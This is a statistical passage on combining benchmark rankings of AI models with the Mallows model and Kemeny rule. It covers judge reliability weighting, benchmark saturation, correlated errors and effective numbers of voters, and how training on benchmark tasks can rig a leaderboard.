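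The same procedure can show whether a single order has any predictive value. In the nine-benchmark example, the Mallows model gives a left-out ballot a probability of about 10% (the geometric mean over all nine), compared with 4% if all 24 orders are equally likely. It predicts eight of the ballots better than chance, but gives the ninth, DBAC, a probability of only 0.04%.

Nine or ten benchmarks can be enough to detect two groups of benchmarks with opposite orderings, but not a modest difference between subjects. If only two benchmarks test translation, leaving one out makes the translation order depend on the other alone. Failing to find separate groups in a small collection is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks share one true order.

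### What to publish when the orders differ

If the checks suggest separate groups, the evaluator should publish an order for each domain so that readers can pick the one that matches their use. The Kemeny rule works the same way within a domain as across the whole collection. For Arena's votes, dividing by language may be more useful than dividing by task. The evaluator can still publish an overall order beside the domain orders, as long as it describes that order as a summary of a chosen mix and gives the number of benchmarks from each domain.

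Splitting the benchmarks by domain leaves fewer votes for each order. At p = 0.7, nine benchmarks that all agree on the order of two neighboring models give odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favor of that order, while three give only 13 to 1. Lower noise within each domain can make up for part of this loss, because real differences between domains no longer inflate φ. For a domain with only one or two benchmarks, a leaderboard should show the individual scores, since a consensus would add nothing.

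When the voters are conflicting metrics, like accuracy and cost, splitting them up leaves one order per metric. For readers who want a compromise, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the majority order if it has no cycles. If it does, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, they recommend publishing the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, together with the conflicts inside the group. They tested this on OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, with accuracy, training time and prediction time as the voters. Of 80 datasets, 40 had a complete majority order and another 21 had one method that beat all the others. In 18 of the remaining 19, the procedure narrowed the seven methods to a smaller group.

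A publisher with room for only one list can choose its top places to serve as many groups as possible, as the algorithms of Haghtalab and colleagues do. A model may then be fourth because it is a large group's favorite, even though most voters prefer the model in fifth place. A higher position no longer means a better model, so the publisher should tell readers that the list is a selection rather than a ranking.

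## Whether every benchmark and every pair of models is equally noisy

Benchmarks can share one true order and still differ in how accurately they reflect it, and some pairs of models are harder to order than others. The Mallows model ignores both differences because it uses a single φ for all benchmarks and pairs. When the noise is unequal, the Kemeny order is often still right, but the odds calculated for it can be far too high.

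### The same nine votes at 51% and at 48 to 1

In the nine-benchmark example, the Mallows model turned A's 6–3 majority over B into odds of about 48 to 1. By a sign test, however, the same split is no evidence against a tie. The test calculates how often two equally good models would split the votes at least this unevenly. Nine coin tosses can fall in 512 ways, and 260 of them are 6–3 or more lopsided, so the probability is 51%.

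The two results differ partly because the Mallows model doesn't allow ties, so its odds only compare "A is better" with "B is better". But even these odds are much weaker if we estimate φ from only the votes on A and B. From six votes out of nine, we would estimate that a benchmark orders this pair correctly two thirds of the time, which gives φ = 0.5 and odds of 2³ = 8 to 1.

The lopsided votes on the other pairs account for the rest, because they lower the estimate of φ. Adding weak models to the leaderboard lowers it further. If all nine benchmarks put a fifth model, E, in last place, the ballots still contain only eight disagreements with the consensus, but they now cover ten pairs of models instead of six.

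| Models on the ballots | Estimated φ | Mallows odds for A over B | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.50 | 8 to 1 | 51% |
| A to D | 0.275 | 48 to 1 | 51% |
| A to D, and one model that is always last | 0.20 | 123 to 1 | 51% |
| A to D, and six models always last in the same order | 0.09 | 1,300 to 1 | 51% |

The votes on A and B are the same in every row. The higher odds would make sense if A and B were as far apart as the other neighbors, because the easy agreement on those pairs would then show how accurate the benchmarks are on A and B too. If A and B are close rivals, agreement on the other pairs doesn't show that.

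The sign test has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the other pairs of models. With nine votes, it reaches the usual 5% threshold only at 8–1 or 9–0. Even if A truly beat B on 78% of benchmarks, as the Mallows model estimates, the vote would be that lopsided only 39% of the time. A p-value of 51% therefore doesn't show that the models are equal.

Scores often show unequal gaps between models that the ballots omit, as on APEX-SWE. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ranked ten models on benchmarks graded by AI judges and found that between two and seven of the nine neighboring pairs were statistically indistinguishable. No single φ fits both those pairs and the clearly separated ones. The problem is worst at the top of the leaderboard, where readers care most, because the leading models are often close and every weak model further down makes the leader's position look safer.

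New models can also make neighbors harder to separate. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) shows that if φ stays fixed, Mallows ballots reverse a smaller share of pairs as the number of options grows. At φ = 0.43, a ballot reverses on average 13% of the pairs among ten models but only 3% among fifty. This happens because each new option enters at the bottom of the true order and leaves the others as far apart as before.

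They found that real rankings better fit a different version of the Mallows model, in which the share of reversed pairs stays constant. New options behave as if they had random quality, so they fall among the existing ones and narrow the gaps between them. To keep the share at 13% with fifty models, φ must rise to about 0.79, which lowers the chance that a vote orders two neighbors correctly from 70% to 56%. Telling neighbors apart then takes about eleven times as many votes. The number of votes needed grows logarithmically with the size of the leaderboard only if φ stays fixed.

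### Error rates that depend on the pair

Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, let the chance of a correct comparison rise with the distance between two options in the true order. If p(k) is the chance for options k places apart, each vote that agrees with a candidate order on such a pair adds ln(p(k)/(1 − p(k))) to that order's score. The order with the highest score is the most likely. If p(k) is the same at every distance, all votes count equally and the most likely order is the Kemeny order.

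They give an example with nine voters. Option a beats b, c and d by 5–4 each, b beats c by 5–4 and d by 7–2, and c beats d by 6–3. These majorities all agree with the order abcd, so it is the Kemeny order. If voters order neighbors correctly 51% of the time, options two places apart 71% of the time, and options three places apart 80% of the time, a vote has a weight of 0.04, 0.92 or 1.38 respectively.

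| Order | Votes in agreement on neighbors | Two places apart | Three places apart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 16 | 12 | 5 | 18.5 |
| bacd | 15 | 10 | 7 | 19.4 |

The votes are about 2.4 times as probable under bacd as under abcd. Voters are nearly guessing between neighbors, so a's 5–4 win over b hardly matters. Instead, b ranks first because it beats the weak option d more clearly than a does. If a vote's weight is exactly proportional to the distance, the Borda order always scores highest, and here that is also bacd.

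Under this rule, removing the worst model from a leaderboard could swap the top two. Suppose voters order neighbors correctly 60% of the time and p(k) rises with distance in the same way. The most likely order of all four options is then bacd, but without d it is abc. This can't happen under the Kemeny rule, because any run of consecutive models in its ranking keeps its order when the others are removed.

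Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate the form of the distance from the data. They take the number of places each item has moved from the true order, raise it to a power α, and add up the results. A larger α makes long moves rarer. For American college teams, they estimated α at about 1.09 in basketball and 0.44 in football, so big upsets are relatively more common in football.

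Neither method solves the problem of A and B, because both still treat swapping first and second place as just as likely as swapping ninth and tenth. The generalized Mallows model of Fligner and Verducci (1986) separates these cases by giving each AI model its own φ, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain. When the ballots are built step by step, B is placed above A on three of the nine, which gives B a φ of 0.5 and brings the odds for A over B back to 8 to 1.

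C never jumps over A or B in the nine ballots, so its estimated φ is 0. That would mean no benchmark could ever put C above either of them, which nine ballots can't establish. Busa-Fekete and colleagues study a compromise, the Mallows Block model, in which groups of options share a φ. An evaluator could use one value for the close rivals at the top and another for the rest, if the groups are clear beforehand.

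In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength, so the order of two close models is automatically less certain. If we treat the pairwise votes in the nine-benchmark example as separate comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 64% chance of beating B on a benchmark, compared with 78% under the Mallows model. A's lead in strength is 0.57 with a standard error of 0.63, so a tie fits the data well. Adding a model that always comes last changes neither the lead nor its standard error.

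### Weighting voters by reliability

Voters also differ in accuracy. Suppose each voter i orders A and B correctly with probability pᵢ, the voters are independent, and both orders are equally likely before the vote. A vote for A from voter i is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as probable if A is better as if B is better. A vote for B has the inverse effect. Multiplying these ratios and taking the logarithm gives

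log odds for A = sum of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over A's voters − the same sum over B's voters

Each vote therefore gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the vote is right. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with this kind of weighting. Researchers now use it to combine answers from several language models, as in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule when all voters are equally accurate, as with repeated answers from one model. A judge that is right half the time gets zero weight, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes. A judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

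Suppose one strong voter is right 90% of the time and two weak voters are each right 60% of the time. The strong vote has a weight of 2.20 and each weak vote has a weight of 0.41. If both weak voters disagree with the strong one, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favor of the strong voter's order, and it would take six weak voters to outweigh the strong one. The strong voter alone is right 90% of the time, but a simple majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so adding weaker voters with equal weight can make the result worse.

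The same weights apply to whole rankings. If benchmark i has its own φᵢ, the probability of the ballots is

φ₁^d₁/Z₁ × φ₂^d₂/Z₂ × … × φₙ^dₙ/Zₙ

The Zs are again the same for every candidate order, so the most likely order is the one with the smallest total distance when benchmark i has weight ln(1/φᵢ) = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014) uses such a model, with a reliability weight for each grader. The search methods for the Kemeny order still work, with weighted margins in place of vote counts.

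Weighting benchmarks by accuracy can reverse an order as well as change its odds. If the six benchmarks that favor A are right 60% of the time and the three that favor B are right 80% of the time, the odds are 5.6 to 1 for B. These weights differ from the ones Artificial Analysis chose for its index, since a company may care a lot about a noisy test.

### How much AI judges differ

An evaluator who doesn't know the true order can estimate a judge's accuracy from how well the judge's votes fit everyone else's. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a discrimination parameter γ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The log odds that a judge prefers the better of two models are γ times the difference in strength. A vote therefore counts for less if the judge is weak or the models are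 close.

In a pool of eight AI judges, the reliability parameter γ ranged from 3.511 for kimi-k2-thinking-turbo to 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so one vote from the first counts as much as about 76 from the second. If a judge with γ = 1 would order a pair correctly 60% of the time, these two would do so 81% and 50.5% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also simulated unequal judges and fitted the data with and without judge weights. Without weights, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true strengths more often as the number of comparisons grew, because equal weighting biases the estimates and extra data narrows the intervals around the wrong values.

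In a test on real data from Chatbot Arena, ten AI judges compared 20 older models. Weighting the judges moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996, where 1 means identical orders. This is good evidence for the weights, because the human votes played no part in the fit. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725, and the interval for GPT-4's score ran from 0.515 to 0.941, so the weighted results don't establish which model was first.

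Another of their tests used six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Weighting raised the correlation with a reference order from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference order came from the weighted method fitted to all the data, so the comparison favors weighting.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) also estimates each judge's reliability without human labels. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, these estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people.

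Judges differ partly in how consistent they are. *Pinned and Still Unstable* asked AI judges for the same verdicts repeatedly at a temperature of zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. But a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake every time. Two of the judges, a Gemini model and Claude Sonnet, ranked 18–29% of the model pairs in opposite orders. If there is one true order, at least one of them was wrong on each of those pairs.

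*Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) warns that "spam rankers", whose votes contain almost no information, can seriously mislead a method that weights all rankers equally. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (Collas, 2020) considers expert and non-expert voters who share one true order but have different noise levels, and gives an algorithm to separate their rankings.

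Such methods are risky with only a few benchmarks. In the nine-benchmark example, the ballot DBAC looks like spam because it reverses four of the six pairs. If an evaluator drops it, φ falls from 0.275 to 0.16, A's margin over B rises from 3 to 4, and the odds for A rise from 48:1 to about 1,600:1. If the dissenting benchmark was right, dropping it removes the best evidence against the consensus. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures agreement with the estimated ranking rather than correctness, and their model assumes that judges make independent errors.

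### Saturated benchmarks as weak voters

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer reliably distinguish them. Suppose a test has 500 questions and two models have true accuracies of 60% and 55%. If their errors are independent, the better model gets the higher score about 95% of the time. If the models improve to 97.5% and 97%, that chance falls to about 69%. The weight of the test's vote on this pair then drops from 2.8 to 0.8, so one unsaturated benchmark with the original weight counts more than three saturated ones combined.

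*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve got the same 143 questions right and none got another 5 right, so 148 questions (36.5%) didn't distinguish any pair. About a third of the questions supplied 69% of the differences between pairs of models. The order of two close models therefore rested on far fewer than 406 questions.

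Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), that is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable. They found 29 benchmarks highly saturated (an index of 0.7 or more), including 14 that were very highly saturated (0.9 or more).

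These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the error. They treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep a few very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.75, which counts as highly saturated, although the gap is three standard errors when calculated from all 1,000 questions. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

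Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since the standard error shrinks as a test gets longer. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Some researchers handle saturation by leaving benchmarks out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and excluded four where the best model barely beat the median one. *Benchmark^2* (2026) instead scores each benchmark by dividing the standard deviation of the models' results by their average, so a spread of 5 points counts nine times as much on a test with an average of 10% as on one with an average of 90%. A wide spread also doesn't guarantee that the models are in the correct order.

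A saturated benchmark that can't separate models scoring 97.5% and 97% will still almost always rank both above a model scoring 80%. A single reliability weight per benchmark can't represent this difference between pairs. Epoch AI's index can, because scores near the ceiling change little with capability on its fitted curves.

### Why the order can survive when the odds do not

The Kemeny order itself depends less on the Mallows formula. Caragiannis and colleagues consider every noise model in which a ballot becomes less probable as its Kendall tau distance from the true order increases, at any rate of decline. They prove that under each of these models, the probability that the Kemeny rule finds the true order approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. The same is true of every rule that returns the majority order when there is no majority cycle.

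The proof pairs each ballot that ranks model a above model b with the ballot you get by swapping the two. If a is truly better than b, the swapped ballot is further from the true order, so it is less probable. Every ballot with b above a belongs to exactly one such pair, so a vote is more likely to rank a above b than b above a. With enough votes, the majority on every pair is therefore correct, and the Kemeny rule returns the true order.

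Caragiannis and colleagues extend this result to noise based on two other distances, the total number of places that models move and the longest move by any one model. They wanted guarantees beyond the Mallows model because real noise may not follow it. They cite Mao and colleagues (2013), who found noise far from the Mallows model's predictions in some real-world settings.

These noise models still treat all ballots at the same distance as equally probable, so they don't cover a case where A and B are harder to order than B and C. The last step of the proof does cover it, because it only requires that independent votes are more likely than not to order each pair correctly. If benchmarks order B and C correctly 99% of the time and A and B 55% of the time, the majorities will still settle on the true order as benchmarks are added. The same holds if some benchmarks are more accurate than others,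 as long as each is right clearly more than half the time, although a weighted vote would need fewer benchmarks.

But a reliable majority can require many benchmarks. If each benchmark has a 55% chance of ordering A and B correctly, it takes about 270 independent benchmarks for the majority to order them correctly with 95% probability. With nine benchmarks, the majority is right 62% of the time.

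The Mallows model uses one noise parameter, φ, for every pair, so its odds don't show when one pair is noisier than the rest. Suppose nine benchmarks rank ten models and agree on every pair except A and B, where they split 5–4 in favor of A. The Kemeny order puts A first, which is the best guess. The estimated φ is about 0.048, so the odds for A over B are 21 to 1, even though 5–4 is the closest split nine votes allow. If benchmarks order this pair correctly only 55% of the time, a one-vote lead gives odds of only 1.2 to 1.

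The Kemeny order also fails, even with an unlimited number of benchmarks, if a shared defect makes most of them favor the worse model in some pair. Weighting benchmarks by agreement doesn't help, because the ones that favor the worse model also agree with one another.

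## Whether the votes are independent

The Mallows argument assumes independent votes, so it doesn't account for benchmarks that make the same errors because they share a defect. Independent benchmarks can still agree, as long as one benchmark's errors carry no information about another's for a given true order. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) include this condition when they restate the result in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*.

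Without independence, the argument no longer favors the Kemeny rule over other rules. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) proves that every voting rule is then the maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model. One such model for a given rule allows each true order to produce only sets of votes from which the rule returns that order. The order the rule returns is then the only one that could have produced the votes. This noise model is contrived, but a leaderboard has only one set of votes, and a single draw from the model can't refute it.

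If the votes are independent, we can show that some methods are not maximum-likelihood rules. Suppose a rule returns the same order for two separate collections of benchmarks. If that order makes each collection most probable, it also makes the two together most probable, because independent probabilities multiply. A maximum-likelihood rule must therefore return the same order for the combined collection. The Kemeny rule does, because an order's total distance from the combined collection is the sum of its total distances from the two parts.

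Conitzer and Sandholm show that the Bucklin rule is not a maximum-likelihood rule for independent votes under any noise model. The rule orders models by how many top places must be counted before each model appears on more than half of the ballots. In their example, it returns abcde for one set of three ballots and for another set of four, but bacde for all seven, where a maximum-likelihood rule for independent votes would return abcde again. The Borda count is a maximum-likelihood rule for independent votes with a different noise model, so the case for the Kemeny rule depends on the Mallows formula as well as independence.

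### Four copies among nine votes

In the nine-benchmark example, four benchmarks rank the models ABCD, two BACD, two ABDC and one DBAC. Suppose the four ABCD benchmarks take their questions from one pool and are near-copies, so they should count as one vote. Of the six remaining votes, A and B get three each, as do C and D. The orders ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC now tie with a total distance of 8 each, and the odds for A over B fall from 48:1 to 1:1.

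A group of four near-copies should usually count as somewhere between one and four votes. If the group counts as w votes, A's margin over B is w − 1. At w = 2, the margin is 1, the estimated φ rises to about 0.35, and the odds for A are about 3 to 1.

We can't determine w from the ballots alone. At φ = 0.275, a Mallows ballot matches the true order 42% of the time, so nine independent benchmarks would also produce about four identical ballots. An evaluator has to find out where the benchmarks' questions and judges come from.

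A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish covers votes that are all correlated to some degree. If n votes on a pair of models have errors with an average correlation of r (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the votes are independent, their average has 1/n of the variance of a single vote. A correlation of r between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each vote shares part of its error with the n − 1 others.

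As the number of benchmarks n grows, the effective number of independent benchmarks approaches 1/r. With r = 0.1, eleven benchmarks count as 5.5 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks can count as more than ten. At p = 0.7, getting ten models fully in order 95% of the time takes 37 independent benchmarks. The formula is only approximate for majorities, but by its estimate the same accuracy would take about 140 benchmarks with r = 0.02, and no number would be enough with r = 0.03.

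### Fifteen thousand rankings from one judge

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, fitted a Mallows model to 15,000 rankings of five AI models. The five were a base Llama model with 8 billion parameters and four copies of it, each trained on human preferences selected or weighted in a different way. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on a list of 75 principles, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times at a temperature of zero, with the answers in a new random order each time.

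The Kemeny order was Hard Panel (trained on a representative panel of 145 people), US-Rep (a sample of US raters), Soft Panel (all raters, weighted to be representative), Full PRISM (all raters, unweighted) and the base model. All 1,000 bootstrap resamples gave the same order.

Sana and colleagues report a fitted φ of 0.219, but their other results show that this value must be θ in the alternative form of the Mallows model, exp(−θd). That makes φ = exp(−0.219) ≈ 0.80.

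| Result | Prediction if φ = 0.219 | Prediction if θ = 0.219 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals that Hard Panel beats, on average (out of 4) | 3.72 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Hard Panel beats US-Rep (next to each other) | 82% | 55% | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel beats Full PRISM (next to each other) | 82% | 55% | 52.0% |
| Hard Panel beats Full PRISM (three places apart) | 98% | 63% | 61.8% |

With φ ≈ 0.80, a single ranking is therefore only slightly better than chance at ordering neighbors, and two independent rankings should agree only slightly more than chance. The Kendall tau correlation between two rankings is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If each ranking gets a pair right with probability p, the expected difference for that pair is (2p − 1)². Averaged over the ten pairs of models, this gives an expected correlation of about 0.04.

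The five rankings of the same question have an average correlation of 0.776. On average, two of them disagree on about 1.1 of the ten pairs of answers, whereas independent rankings would disagree on 4.8. This is expected, since GPT-5.2 read the same five answers each time. Most of the variation comes from differences between questions, so ranking the same question again doesn't give a new sample of it.

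The common order accounts for 0.04 of the correlation, which leaves about 0.77 between repeats. By Kish's formula, five repeats count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.77) ≈ 1.23 independent votes, and all 15,000 rankings count as about 3,700. The 12,000 extra rankings, four per question, added about as much information as ranking 700 more questions once each would have.

The paper's 95% intervals for the win rates support this estimate. The main text describes them as question-level, and they are about as wide as 3,500 to 4,900 independent votes would give. For the consensus orders, however, the appendix describes a bootstrap that resamples single rankings, which treats the repeats as independent and makes the uncertainty look about half as large as it is.

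The order still holds up as a description of GPT-5.2's verdicts. Its least certain comparison is Soft Panel's 52–48 lead over Full PRISM, and resampling whole questions would reverse that lead in only a few of every 1,000 samples. The Mallows odds are much less believable. A 52–48 split of 15,000 votes is a margin of 600, which gives odds of about 10⁵⁷ to 1 at φ = 0.80. Scaling the margin down to 3,700 voters still gives 10¹⁴ to 1, because the Mallows model does not allow for a near-tie at this φ.

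Even 3,700 may be too high, since there are 40 questions for each principle. If rankings of different questions on the same principle had a correlation of just 0.05, the effective number would drop to about 1,100.

Adding more questions also can't remove bias in the judge, GPT-5.2. In these rankings, the longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues call this a mild preference that doesn't explain the main ranking, and longer answers may be better. But the preference for length is larger than Soft Panel's two-point lead over Full PRISM, so that lead could shrink or reverse with a judge less influenced by length.

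Suppose that judges' long-run rates of preferring Soft Panel have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Using one judge then gives an error of 3 points, and using a limited number of questions gives a separate error of 0.8 points. The combined error is 3.1 points, and ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 3.0. Ten unrelated judges, each ranking a different set of 300 questions once, would reduce it to 1.3 points with a fifth as many rankings as the single judge.

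The effective number of voters is therefore about 3,700 if the order is meant to estimate how GPT-5.2 ranks the five models, but only one if it is meant to estimate how judges in general would rank them.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

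The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Kohli estimates that this rate would be about 0.02% for independent judges.

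Hard or ambiguous items could make unrelated judges err on the same items. Kohli allowed for this by giving each simulated judge different error rates on easy, medium and hard items, but this explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Choosing judges from different companies lowered their correlation only slightly. The average was 0.389 across companies and about 0.44 within them, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.456. Kohli also had them choose the better of two answers, which is closer to what leaderboard judges do, and on that task the nine judges counted as 1.99 independent votes.

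Newer judges show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. They also tested two "decision models", which write no reasoning and only return a probability for each permitted answer. When one of them, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On a set of rated assistant replies, agreement averaged 0.66 among Jev and the language models and 0.31 between these models and the human ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

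Some of that shared error is harmless for a leaderboard. On six of the seven panels with graded scales, all these judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. If a judge is equally strict with every AI model, the order doesn't change. Errors that depend on the question, not on which model answered it, also tend to cancel out over many questions.

Errors that depend on which model wrote the answer don't cancel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors by having one model judge the others, with its own answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key. Among 71 models, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. The judge therefore accepted many wrong answers that it shared and rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong.

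For example, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 70, including 65 of the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge gives the weaker model 65 + 9 = 74 points. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 78 of the judge's 80. It shares about five wrong answers with the judge, so it gets 78 + 5 = 83 points. The judge's scores put the two models 9 points apart when the true gap is 20, which makes the top of the leaderboard look closer than it is.

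The order changes when one model resembles the judge more than another does. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve each vote but reduce the effective number of voters.

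### Shared questions and shared skills

Benchmarks can also depend on each other because they share questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found about 100 pairs of identical questions between MMLU and SeaEval, about 100 between GSM8K and ToolQA, and about 80 between the MATH benchmark and MMLU's mathematics section. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this many copies can barely affect its ranking of the models. Copies matter more for a small benchmark that consists largely of them.

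Leaked questions cause another kind of dependence, because a model trained on the questions of several public benchmarks will score too high on all of them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) looked for signs of leaks by estimating, for each question in 11 benchmarks, how often a model without the required ability would still answer correctly. Many questions had unusually high rates, which could mean that models had memorized them, but a multiple-choice question with implausible wrong options would also have a high rate.

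Leaks can occur within a benchmark too. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) found that 136 of the 20,160 test questions in TMMLU+, another multiple-choice exam, also appeared word for word in the parts meant for training, validation or worked examples. An evaluator who puts worked examples in the prompt could show a model the question it is about to answer. But these questions make up only 0.7% of the test, so they matter little for the ranking unless two models are almost tied.

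Some benchmarks give nearly the same ranking without sharing any questions. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard across 4,576 models. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. The paper's measure of breadth was 1.7, where 1 would mean that all six benchmarks varied together and 6 that they varied independently.

The Mallows model expects benchmarks to agree because they reflect the same true order. It requires only their errors to be independent, so the correlation that matters is what remains after removing the ability they are all meant to measure. The breadth of 1.7 is therefore not the effective number of voters. Six benchmarks that measured one ability perfectly would have a breadth of 1, yet each would give the correct order.

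Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, come close to measuring whether the votes are independent. They collected scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as pointing at objects and judging distances. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487. It fell to 0.250 after they estimated each model's general capability from nine unrelated benchmarks and removed its effect.

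If the leaderboard is meant to rank general capability, the 0.250 correlation is shared error, and the 12 benchmarks are equivalent to 12/(1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3.2 independent voters. If it is meant to rank physical skills, some of that correlation comes from the ability the benchmarks are supposed to share, so the effective number is higher. The scores alone can't separate shared error from shared ability, because the distinction depends on what the evaluator wants to rank.

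### Training on the benchmark's own tasks

A developer can also create dependence on purpose by training a model on a benchmark's tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare this to bribing voters. Each task is a voter, and training on a task moves the developer's model to the top of that task's ballot while the other models keep their relative order.

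In the nine-benchmark example, B's developer can put B ahead of A by training on only two of the benchmarks that rank ABCD. Their ballots become BACD, and A's 6–3 lead becomes a 5–4 lead for B. Training on a third gives B a 6–3 lead. The total distance from the new Kemeny order, BACD, is then 8 again, so φ is still 0.275 and the Mallows odds are 48 to 1 for B, the same as they were for A before the training.

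Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks each model would need to train on to reach first place in two real collections, one of 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and one of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the median over all models.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
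| Beating or tying every rival by majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

The majority row is closest to the Kemeny rule, because a model that beats every rival by majority always comes first in the Kemeny order. The Kemeny rule may require somewhat fewer tasks when the majorities contain a cycle. The average share of rivals beaten gives the same order as the Borda count if there are no ties. It is the hardest to manipulate for a typical model, because the model has to overtake many rivals on many tasks.

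But a typical model is far from first place, and developers of close contenders have more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could lead after training on five tasks or fewer if the ranking uses average scores, compared with about 22 under the average share of rivals beaten and 15 under the majority rule. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer could move two models past the current leader under average scores, but none under the other two rules.

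These counts assume that training gives the model a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. Real training may fall short of a perfect score, which would raise the number of tasks needed. It may also improve results on similar tasks the developer didn't train on, which would lower the number.

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count. That offers little protection, because a standard solver finds the answer for collections of this size.

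### Resampling, merging and choosing benchmarks

The simplest correction is to resample whole groups of dependent votes. For Sana and colleagues' data, that means resampling questions and keeping each question's five rankings together. Gordienko and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling accounts instead of models, because the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, many of which had uploaded several close variants.

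In the nine-benchmark example, suppose the four ABCD benchmarks form one group and each of the other five is its own group. If we draw six groups with replacement from these six, A finishes above B in 69% of the samples, ties in 9% and finishes below in 21%. Resampling the nine ballots separately put A above B in 86%. Resampling by group gives a more realistic level of confidence, but it doesn't change the consensus, which still counts the four ABCD benchmarks as four votes.

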